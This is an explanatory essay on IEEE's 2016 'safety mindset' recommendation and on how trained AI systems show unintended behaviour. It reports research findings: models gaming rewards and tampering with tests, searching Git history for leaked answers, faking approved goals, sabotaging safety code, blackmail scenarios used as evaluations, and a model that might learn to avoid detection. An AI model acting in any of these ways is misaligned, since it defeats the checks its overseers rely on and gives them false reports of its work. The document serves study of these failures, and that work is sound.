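# The Safety Mindset in AI Engineering: Anticipating Unintended Behaviour and Designing for Social and Moral Norms

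## What a safety mindset is and what IEEE recommended

A safety mindset is the habit of asking how a design could fail or cause harm, and acting on the answer before it does. In December 2016, a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with over 400,000 members, recommended this habit to teams building advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The committee took the idea from computer security, where the expert Bruce Schneier had described it in 2008 as the "security mindset".

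In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) contrasted engineers, who think about how to make a product work, with security people, who think about how someone could make it fail. His first example is a child's ant farm. The buyer writes an address on a card that comes in the box, and the company mails the ants there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he put on the card.

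The ant farm works as intended, but its weakness is an unstated assumption that the person filling in the card lives at the address on it.

*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, addresses the objection that sending someone ants by post does little harm. Schneier's own essay offers part of an answer. He described a student who got her car back from a dealership by giving only her last name, and then asked whether a thief could do the same. How much that gap matters depends on liability and insurance, which Schneier counted as specialist knowledge, but specialists can judge it only after someone has noticed it.

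Some of his readers thought the contrast unfair to engineers. One, commenting under the essay as Fred P, objected that good engineering already requires thinking about failures, intentional or not. Another, Pat Cahalan, argued that engineers do study failure, but mostly failure with no intelligence behind it, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security people study someone gaming the system on purpose. Cahalan's version seems better. A safety mindset is also wider than the security mindset he describes, since a safety engineer has to think about both kinds of failure.

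AI complicates Cahalan's line, because a system that searches for ways to reach a goal can find the kind of gap an attacker would look for, even when there is no attacker. In *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, complained that writers on machine ethics tend to ask how a proposed solution will work and seldom how it will fail. One such proposal was an AI that was meant to be safe because it only predicted well and gave text answers. It would choose each answer because it predicted that the answer would bring about the user's stated goal. Viliam Bur pointed out that if a patient asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the system could reply that death was near and certain. It would give this answer because it predicted that the patient would then commit suicide, which would end the disease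 at no cost. MIRI added that endless scepticism is pointless too, and that researchers still have to weigh how probable each failure is.

### The recommendation of 2016

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft on the ethics of AI, includes a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning future systems with very broad abilities) and the superintelligence that might follow it. The committee behind the chapter recommended that teams developing such systems cultivate a "safety mindset" to "identify and preempt unintended and unanticipated behaviors". It cited Schneier's essay for the term, although Schneier wrote only of a security mindset. The word "safety" suits the chapter because most of it concerns systems that go wrong without anyone attacking them.

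To follow the committee's reasons, a newcomer needs three terms.

A *trained model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, often billions, which a training procedure has adjusted using examples. Engineers write the procedure and choose the examples, but they do not write the rules the finished model follows and cannot read those rules in the code. This is a large part of why a model can surprise the people who made it.

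An *objective function* is a formula that gives each result a score. If θ stands for the model's numbers and J for the objective function, training adjusts θ to make J(θ) high. J is always a stand-in for what the designers care about. If a video site's J counts minutes watched, training favours whatever keeps people watching, even if they regret it the next morning, because J doesn't measure regret.

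An *agent* is a system that works towards a goal by repeatedly taking in information, choosing an action and observing the result. A chatbot that answers one question is barely an agent, but the same model clearly is one when it is told to book a trip and given access to a mailbox and a payment card.

The committee argued that unwanted behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and it measured capability by the complexity of a system's objective function, its autonomy and the range of tasks it can perform. It did not explain why each of these matters, but the reasons are fairly clear. A more complex objective leaves more room for the formula to differ from its intended purpose. More autonomy means fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake, and a wider range of tasks means more situations that nobody has tested. The committee warned that in a sufficiently capable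 system, even a small defect or a mistaken assumption could have a very large impact.

The IEEE committee also wanted the work done early because safety may be hard to add afterwards. It drew an analogy with the programming language C, whose designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special null character instead of storing the text's length at the front. This saved memory and looked elegant, but it left C programs open to buffer overflows, in which too long an input spills into neighbouring memory and can give an attacker control. In 2016 the committee still ranked these among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities, and it thought the designers could perhaps have avoided them by considering security at the start. The analogy supports early attention to safety, but it offers less evidence on whether designers could have known at the start which of their choices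 would matter.

The committee attached a programme of work to the habit. Teams should:

- contribute to research on known safety problems;
- build tools that let operators understand a system's reasoning;
- develop secure environments for testing potentially unsafe systems;
- make systems fail gracefully when inputs are hostile or unfamiliar;
- keep systems "corrigible", so that operators can shut them down and modify them without resistance.

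The committee also wanted systems to be "safe by design", and it wanted institutions to set up review boards.

The chapter gives no method for cultivating the mindset and no test of whether a team has it, so a team could complete every item on the committee's list and still fail to ask awkward questions about its own design. Schneier suspected that the mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or even document forgery, and he was following an undergraduate course at the University of Washington because its professor, Tadayoshi Kohno, was trying to teach it.

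### Unintended and unanticipated behaviour

The committee paired "unintended" with "unanticipated", sometimes using "and" and sometimes "or", and defined neither. Behaviour is unintended if the designers did not want it, even if they foresaw it, and unanticipated if they did not foresee it, even if it is harmless. Four hypothetical systems illustrate the combinations.

| | Designers foresaw it | Designers did not foresee it |
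|---|---|---|
| **Designers want it, or welcome it** | A translation model translates between the languages in its training examples. | A model trained to continue English text turns out to be good at correcting grammar. |
| **Designers do not want it** | A spam filter sends a few genuine letters to the junk folder. Its makers measured the rate and accepted it. | A model for sorting job applications marks down people who took parental leave, because career gaps counted against applicants in its training examples. |

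The spam filter's errors are unintended but anticipated. Foresight does not excuse them, since somebody who misses a job offer is still harmed, but it does mean that the filter's makers made a decision they can be asked to defend. In the case of the job applications there was no such decision, because nobody thought of parents and so nobody weighed the harm to them against the benefit to the employer.

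The grammar skill is harmless, and the designers have good reason to be pleased with it. They also have reason to worry, because if they did not expect the skill, they probably did not test for it, and the next unexpected skill may be less welcome. The same skill can also belong in different rows depending on how it is used. An unexpected ability to find errors in code, for example, can help a programmer fix them or help an attacker break into a computer system.

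The committee's two verbs, "identify" and "pre-empt", refer to separate tasks. Identifying a behaviour moves it from the right-hand column of the table to the left, and pre-empting it means changing the design so that it does not happen. If a team identifies a behaviour but does not pre-empt it, the behaviour becomes an accepted side effect, whether or not anyone formally accepted it. However hard a team thinks, it will fail to anticipate some behaviour until it occurs, so it also needs general limits on what the system can do.

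A behaviour that a team has ruled out in the laboratory can also appear after deployment. IEEE SA (2023), the standards arm of IEEE, observed in a statement on generative AI that data, algorithms, sensors and actuators all bring "unanticipated impacts" when they enter social settings that keep changing. The sorting model might do little damage at a firm where a person reads every application, but a great deal at one that automatically rejects low scorers.

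### Hazard, harm and reliability

Safety engineers distinguish between harms and hazards. A *harm* is an injury to people or damage to something they value, such as their money, privacy or the place where they live. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. For example, a delivery robot parked across a fire exit is a hazard, but it leads to harm only if there is a fire.

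The distinction matters in practice because the robot's designers can control where it parks but not whether a fire starts, so they should work on the hazard. It also affects what counts as evidence. If the robot blocks exits for a hundred days and nobody is hurt, a company that records only injuries will record no problem.

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what its specification requires for a stated time under stated conditions. If T is the time at which the system first departs from its specification, its reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t). Harmful behaviour lowers a system's reliability only if it violates the specification.

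So a reliable system can be unsafe. A drug pump may deliver exactly the dose a nurse types in, year after year, even when the decimal point is in the wrong place. The pump has met its specification every time, and R(t) is close to 1. Bur's imaginary medical adviser has the same fault, since it achieved exactly the goal the patient stated.

An unreliable system can also be safe. A robot lawnmower that stops its blade twenty times in an afternoon because its sensor mistakes shadows for children is a poor lawnmower, but it does not hurt anyone. It is safe only because a stopped lawnmower is harmless. An aircraft engine has no such safe state in mid-flight, so its safety does depend on reliability. This may be why people so easily confuse safety with reliability.

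The same confusion occurs in AI. On its group page for the ethics programme, IEEE says that safety is a well-established concept in reliability engineering, but that people often misunderstand it when they apply it to sociotechnical systems, which include people and institutions as well as machines. For example, a model that gives the expected answer 99 times in 100 is reliable to that degree on that test. But we can't learn from its accuracy score what happens the other time, or whether the expected answers were good ones.

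### The history and standing of the document

According to IEEE SA (2018), IEEE formally established its Global Initiative on the ethics of AI in April 2016. Over a hundred contributors completed a first draft by 13 December, and IEEE published it and asked for comments by the following March. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who co-chaired one of the committees, stressed in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) that the text was "not set in stone". Readers sent more than two hundred pages of comments, and some found the draft rather Western.

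IEEE published a second draft in December 2017. Its summary is more cautious about advanced AI than the first draft. In 2016 the committee stated as fact that unanticipated or unintended behaviour becomes increasingly dangerous as systems grow more capable. The 2017 summary attributes this claim to "some theories", and its heading refers to "alleged" artificial general intelligence.

Both drafts contained only "candidate recommendations", a label IEEE chose to avoid implying that they were final. Committees were to vote on them before the final version. The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, included the chapter on social and moral norms but not the one on safety. Its acknowledgements thanked the committees on autonomous weapons, extended reality, and the safety of AGI and superintelligence, whose chapters were missing "for timing reasons". Those chapters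 could still appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had passed review and IEEE had accepted them. Nothing in this suggests that IEEE rejected the advice on a safety mindset, but it did not adopt it either.

Even the First Edition is not binding. IEEE offered it as guidance for governments, businesses and the public to consider. The disclaimers to the 2017 draft were blunter, stating that it was not a code of conduct or an IEEE policy statement and, in capital letters, that it was "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". This matters to engineers because a standard sets out requirements that a company can claim to meet and an assessor can check. The initiative did inspire several standards projects, including IEEE 7000, on turning values into system requirements.

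In 2023 the initiative's executive committee agreed on a renewed programme, the Global Initiative 2.0. IEEE announced plans for a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", meant to build a "Safety First Principle" into AI from the outset, and for a community of "AI Safety Champions". The report's aim is similar to that of the missing chapter. In October 2026 the programme's page still described the report as future work. A search that month found neither a published version of the chapter nor a finished successor, so anyone citing IEEE on the safety mindset still has to cite a draft.

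## How unintended behaviour arises in trained systems

When IEEE's safety committee told teams to work on known safety problems, the first list it pointed to came from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their subject was accidents, meaning cases where a designer had a task in mind but the finished system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They described five kinds of problem, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

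- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking.* Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- *Scalable oversight.* Nobody has time to check everything it throws away, so it has to learn from a few answers that a sweet wrapper is rubbish and a phone is not.
- *Unsafe exploration.* While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
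- *Distribution shift.* It uses the habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues grouped problems of unintended behaviour by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, and the oversight problem comes from a good objective that is impractical to evaluate often. Exploration and distribution shift can cause harm even when the objective is right. This grouping helps engineers choose a fix, since changing the objective won't help a robot that fails in a factory only because it wasn't trained in one.

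Later experiments found two more causes of unintended behaviour that the list does not clearly cover. Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, and parts that each work as specified can produce unintended behaviour when combined.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used to train or test a system without doing what the measure was meant to track. It can occur without malice or any fault in the training procedure. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. If a shortcut earns the same reward as the intended behaviour, training reinforces both equally.

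The standard example is the boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016). OpenAI trained the agent to play CoastRunners, a game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. OpenAI had assumed that getting a high score would involve finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

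DeepMind (2020) explained the boat as a failure of *reward shaping*, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward unless the shaping rewards are "potential-based". Roughly, this means giving every position a fixed number Φ, higher near the finish, and rewarding each move by Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). The shaping rewards then sum to zero over any loop that returns the boat to where it started. This works for a race because distance to the finish is easy to measure, but it helps less when training a model to write good software, because nobody has a formula for progress.

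Language models trained to write software now show the same behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

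METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. The cheating therefore damaged both the model's work and the measurement people would use to judge the model. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR said the review changed none of its conclusions.

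Cheating is sometimes hard to tell apart from an unusual solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by using coding tasks that have no honest solution, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated. Leading models often passed these tests.

### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Training rewards good behaviour only on the cases it includes, so it cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on all of those cases, and the model may have learned either one.

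A good average score in training can hide errors that become common in use. Suppose one kind of case makes up 1 in 10,000 training examples but 1 in 10 cases in use, and a model always gets it wrong. Those mistakes add 0.01 percentage points to its error rate in training and 10 points in use. Amodei and colleagues worried most about silent failures of this sort, where the system acts as confidently as before and nobody gets a warning.

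*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a small change in the prompt between training and testing can change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression. A program checked each answer, and the models could tamper with the check. During training, each prompt included an extra sentence saying that the test would pass perfectly if the model did "this" without errors. Both models tampered with the check almost every time, but rarely did so when the researchers removed the sentence for testing.

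In this case the shift was deliberate and the change was for the better. But a tester who had seen only prompts without the sentence would have missed a behaviour that appeared nearly every time the sentence was included.

Shifts between test suites can matter just as much. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model hacked its reward more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually did so in every run. METR suggested that this was because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the surrounding software was different. A team that had tested o3 only on HCAST would have badly underestimated how often it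 could hack its reward on other tasks.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general. They gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, a small amount of further training on insecure code, about 6,000 examples according to Boing Boing (2025). In each example, a user asked for code and received code with a security hole that the answer did not mention. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, deceived people or gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

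Truthful AI found the effect unexpectedly while testing how much models understood about themselves, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported. Truthful AI's director, Owain Evans, told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on AI risk, that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. Before publishing, his team ran what he called "a little survey", which asked people to predict the result before seeing it, and they did not expect it. This is useful evidence because a surprising result quickly starts to look obvious. But the survey was small, and it did not test whether a team that had spent weeks looking for flaws in its own training plan would have done better.

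Two controls narrowed down the cause. Training on the same examples with the security holes removed produced no misalignment. Training on insecure code produced little when the user had asked for such code, for instance to teach a class on computer security. So insecure code was not enough by itself, and the misalignment seems to depend on the assistant harming someone who trusted it.

Evans tentatively suggested that a language model learns from its training text what sorts of characters exist, and that training it as an assistant makes it play one of them. On this account, training a model to secretly sabotage code is more likely to produce a generally bad character than one that sabotages Python code but is scrupulously kind about everything else, because the second character is much stranger. He stressed that nobody fully understands the effect and that neural networks can also learn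 very narrow habits.

#### Reward hacking as the cause

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that answered the objection that the earlier experiment was contrived, since nobody would train a real product on 6,000 examples of sabotage. They used the company's own training tasks for coding, some of which had loopholes. As the model learned to exploit the loopholes, it also became misaligned on matters unrelated to code. It pretended to have goals its makers would approve of and cooperated with malicious users. Evans said that when the researchers let it help with a real safety-research codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

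The most reliable remedy found was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks, but the hacking no longer leads to broader misbehaviour. This resembles the classroom control in Betley's experiment, where permission also changed what the same act implied about the character performing it.

Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the finding outside Anthropic in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. In the prompt, they included hints about the available hacks, such as making the program exit before the tests ran or writing the expected answers into the code. They ran each condition five times and gave each run a misalignment score, which averaged eight ratings from an automated auditor with the results of two scenarios. In one,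 the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague. Runs that learned to hack without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation, the scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack.

Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in another replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When a reader asked about this, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates of misalignment and the wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

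Inoculation can stop a known problem from spreading, but somebody has to notice the problem first, because the developer has to name the behaviour in the prompt.

#### How solid the effect is

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate changes with the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and that a loss of ability can look like a change in behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length.

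*Position* (2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with Evans's explanation, using training data with nothing malicious in it. A model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses, or 5.9 percent. Training on preferences for toilet humour and similar things led to a rate of 4.5 percent, compared with 4.0 percent in an earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code. If harmless data can produce misaligned answers, an explanation based on a malicious character is at best incomplete.

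These criticisms make the existing percentages hard to trust, but they don't make the phenomenon easier to anticipate. A team could read every example in a data set like the aesthetic one, find nothing wrong, and still be surprised by the model. Evans described a case at Anthropic, which had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure how dangerous the models might be without safeguards. The models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that Anthropic hadn't intended and didn't at first know about.

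### Parts that work alone and fail together

In its 2016 draft, IEEE advised engineers to use "black-box" components, whose workings they do not fully understand, only with "extraordinary caution". But even a component with excellent documentation can cause problems, because a specification usually describes one part, and a fault can lie between parts, where no specification applies.

Git, the program that most software projects use to record their history, stores every saved version of a project as a *commit*, and names such as "main" point to particular commits. If someone deletes a name or moves it back to an older commit, the newer commits stay on the disk until a separate clean-up, which helps anyone who has thrown away work by mistake.

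Developers often train coding models on real bugs that people have already fixed. They copy the project, reset it to the version before the fix, and reward the model if its repair passes the tests. But unless someone has cleaned out the Git history, the finished fix may still be on the disk, and a model searching for a way to pass the tests could copy it. This can happen even when Git and the tests work correctly.

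According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, the public training environment SWE-Gym exposed the fix in this way, and another environment left reference solutions on a separate branch. The developers had audited their environments before training, but they still made 305 corrections across 114 environment repositories during the run, as increasingly capable agents tried to maximise their reward. Some of these corrections were for broken tasks rather than leaks.

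Removing access to leaked answers does not stop models from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. Gui had removed the projects' later history and blocked network access, so there was no answer to find, but nearly every model looked for one. Typically, a model first tried to solve the task legitimately, got stuck, and then searched the project's history, Git's raw storage, and finally the whole disk.

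Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked. The leaks in *Avalon-M1* make that plausible, but an experiment on finished models can't show where they learned it. Gui's most serious category also includes some commands used in ordinary troubleshooting, such as listing installed packages, so the results may include some honest work. The warning about ordinary computers still seems right, because the same sweep on a developer's own machine would reach private files and passwords.

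One stage of training can also make the results of a later stage worse. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. This stage passed its check, since the model spoke well of reward hacking even when challenged. But when they then trained the model on the hackable problems, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. The documents alone had already made the model somewhat worse in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that scenario. A developer who tested only what the model said about reward hacking would have wrongly concluded that the documents had worked.

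### The 2016 list in released models

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) found a real-world case that fits the definition of each of three problems on the list. For the language models of 2025 and 2026, the evidence is strongest for reward hacking. METR found it in o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and R&D World quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Most of the detailed evidence comes from tests, which are easier to inspect than customers' conversations.

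Distribution shift also appears, at least in the sense that o3's behaviour depended heavily on which tasks it faced. The best-known example of the scalable oversight problem is probably the overly flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, since a user's approval is an easy substitute for checking whether an answer was good.

Side effects are harder to count separately from reward hacking, because an agent that passes a test by altering the test file both hacks its reward and damages the user's project. Unsafe exploration is mostly a problem during training, because a typical language model no longer learns by trial and error once customers are using it.

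### Whether capability makes it worse

IEEE claims that unintended behaviour grows more dangerous as systems become more capable. Part of the support for this comes from Amodei and colleagues, who noted that a complex environment contains more things to damage and that it may take a sophisticated agent to hack its reward in a dangerous way. A simple calculation shows one way the claim could be true and what other conditions it requires.

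Suppose a system chooses among n options. Each has a true value V, but the system can measure only a score S = V + E, where E is an error. Let V and E be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system picks the option with the highest score, and a more capable system searches more options.

S then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Since V and E have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any score, so the winner's true value averages about 1.8. With 10,000 options, the best draw averages 3.85, which gives an average score of about 5.4 and an average true value of about 2.7.

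So the score overstates the true value by about 2.7 for the more capable system, up from about 1.8 for the less capable one. But the true value also rises, so the more capable system still makes the better choice. If all errors were like this, a longer search would make scores more misleading without making the outcome worse.

The result changes if large errors are more common. Suppose that one option in 1,000 exploits a flaw that adds 10 points to its score without adding to its value. A search of 100 options usually misses the flaw, but a search of 10,000 almost always finds it. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no average, is a more extreme case. With Cauchy errors, an option with a large score s has an expected true value of about 2/s, because a very large score is nearly always due to a very large error.

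| Options searched | True value of the winner, normal errors | With a rare 10-point flaw | With Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | under 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 | under 0.001 |

With the rare flaw, searching 10,000 options instead of 100 leads to a worse choice, even though the average winning score rises from about 4 to 12. An even longer search recovers some of the loss, because it finds so many flawed options that a few are also good. With Cauchy errors, the winner ends up about as good as an option picked at random.

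This proves that optimising harder against an imperfect measure can make things worse, but does not always do so. The outcome depends on how large the rarest errors are, which designers seldom know. Even in the Cauchy case, the result only falls to that of an average choice. For active harm, the errors have to come at the expense of value, as when the cleaning robot gets its reward by switching off its cameras and leaving the mess. Real systems also don't draw independent options from a fixed list, and their capability involves more than the length of a search.

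The experiments tend to support IEEE's claim but do not settle it. In *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models generally cheated more. Evans's team found that insecure code affected weaker models much less than GPT-4o, perhaps because they did not understand what was wrong with it, although other narrow data sets did misalign weaker models. But in Gui's results, attempts to find the answer were rare on easy problems, so a model that finds more problems easy might cheat less on the same work, at least until its users give it harder work.

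A fall in detected cheating is not necessarily a good sign. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

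## Asking how a design could fail

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky turned Schneier's way of thinking into a set of working habits in *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety. He had systems smarter than people in mind, but most of the habits also apply to less capable ones.

### Yudkowsky's habits

Yudkowsky wanted designers to presume that their next safety scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attempt to break it. Earlier schemes had turned out to be incomplete, so the next one probably would too. He also noted that people are good at finding arguments for whatever they set out to show. If most schemes fail, a designer who sets out to show how a scheme fails will usually be arguing for something true.

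He also wanted designers to search for options that score higher than the one they have in mind. His main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that chooses whatever actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives through a sensor. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control this number and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the reward channel itself. AIXI's formula ranks seizing the channel above obeying the programmers, so this form of reward hacking isn't a malfunction.

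No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its precise formula made Hay's point hard to dispute. This is one reason Yudkowsky favoured mathematical proposals. The designer of a vague proposal can answer every criticism by saying they didn't mean that.

Designers search half-heartedly for faults in their own work, so they also need outsiders to check it. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher in college that he thought was brilliant. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a homework exercise.

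Yudkowsky takes an example from AI. The researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Science does help with compression, since a law of physics summarises many observations. But Yudkowsky found an option that would score much higher. The AI could build devices that send it encrypted streams of zeros and later reveal the key. Each stream would look random until the AI received the key, which would let it compress the stream to almost nothing. Yudkowsky thought Schmidhuber might have been reluctant to look for such an option because he valued science and art himself.

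Another habit is to treat an exotic failure as a sign that the design is wrong. Yudkowsky takes an example from the Princeton blog. Companies that wanted no replies to their automatic emails often used a made-up sender address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't control. Then someone registered the domain and received their stray mail, including bounced messages with bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have foreseen this by thinking hard about where replies might go, but they could have avoided it without any foresight by using only addresses they controlled.

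Yudkowsky's other example is a space probe whose operating system would crash if seven planets lined up perfectly. The planets won't line up during the mission, but he said that NASA's engineers would still fix the bug, because the software is not supposed to crash at all.

The chance that the planets line up is negligible, but the bug still matters because it shows that the programmers misunderstood their own code. That raises the chance of other faults, which is not negligible, so taking the bug seriously is consistent with MIRI's advice to weigh how probable each failure is. This reasoning works best for handwritten code. Testers can always find odd inputs that a trained model gets wrong, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. The team can still treat such a failure as a warning, but may have to respond by limiting what the model is allowed to do.

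Yudkowsky preferred a system that does not seek harm to one that people must outwit. He described a builder who protects a password with a locked fortress and a mathematical proof that the program only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer can still get the password by timing the answers. The program compares a guess with the password one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess takes slightly longer if its first letter is right. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible 20-letter passwords using a 26-letter alphabet, but an attacker who works letter by letter needs at most 520 different guesses. The attacker does have to repeat each guess many times to average out delays.

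If a proof and a fortress can both fail because of something this simple, containing a system smarter than its makers looks hopeless. So Yudkowsky wanted the first line of defence to be an AI with no inclination to hurt anyone, with fail-safes only as a second line. Under his proposed "Omni Test", a design is wrong if the AI would harm people given unlimited knowledge and power, even if it is currently too weak to do damage. Designers can apply this test on paper to a formula such as AIXI's, but they can only guess the result for a trained model, because nobody can observe how it would behave with unlimited power.

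### Ordinary paranoia and deeper security

A team could adopt all of these habits and still do little more than block one imagined attack after another. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky (2017) called this "ordinary paranoia". In his view, the deeper skill is to remove the assumptions that a system's safety depends on.

An ordinary paranoid programmer designing a password system worries that an attacker might read the password file, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. They might then encrypt that key too, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places. If an attacker had a 1 percent chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be 1 in 100 trillion only if those chances were independent. They are not, because an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly can get every key at once. The extra code that hides the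 keys may contain the bug that makes this possible.

A better solution is to store only a *hash* of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file still doesn't have a password that the system will accept, so the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk.

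To practise this skill, Yudkowsky suggested writing down the "safety-story", the argument for why a system is secure, as a list of plain facts. For example, he replaced "The password is too hard to guess", which only expresses a hope, with two facts. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (here, at least 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities), and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. An attacker therefore has at most about a 1 in 1,100 chance of guessing any one password.

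The limit of a trillion guesses needs support too. Yudkowsky assumed at least one second between guesses, an attack lasting less than a month and fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections, which allow about 780 billion guesses. But this limit holds only if every guess goes through the login page. A commenter who had worked in computer security pointed out that someone who steals the stored passwords can test guesses offline, where the server can't slow them down. At a billion guesses a second, they could try all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in 13 days. Yudkowsky's list was specific enough for a reader to find the missing assumption, which is what he wanted from the exercise.

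Yudkowsky's AI example is a system that might improve itself overnight. A colleague doubted that the system would gain power so fast. Yudkowsky replied that the design should not depend on anyone guessing the speed correctly. The system should measure its own improvement and, if it passes a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer approves the change. An operator who has to notice a problem and press a button may be too slow, but a system that waits for approval is safe however fast it improves, as long as the measurement and the suspension work.

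Yudkowsky suspected that many people can't learn the deeper skill. Another commenter, who had just taken a course in computer security, doubted that it was a separate skill. The course's exam scores formed a single hump, whereas an ability that people either have or lack should produce two. That is weak evidence, since an exam tests what the course taught. The commenter also made what seems a stronger point, that most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia and so could gain a lot just by spending time on security. The distinction between blocking an attack and removing an assumption is useful even if the two skills lie on a continuum.

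### Why optimisation resembles attack

The case for borrowing these habits from computer security rests on an analogy between strong optimisation and attack. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To build a bridge, engineers need to find one design that stands.
2. To build a secure system, they need a design that survives every attack its opponents can find.
3. A system that optimises strongly can find rare flaws in its objective, much as an attacker finds rare flaws in a program.
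4. So people who design such systems need the habits of security engineers, even if nobody is attacking.

Yudkowsky used logical notation as a metaphor for the contrast between bridges and security. The bridge problem has the form ∃d: d stands, meaning that there is a design d that stands. The security problem has the form ∃d ∀a: d survives a, meaning that there is a design d that survives every attack a. A designer can demonstrate success on the first problem with a single bridge, but security requires surviving every attack, and a thousand failed attacks don't prove that the next one will fail.

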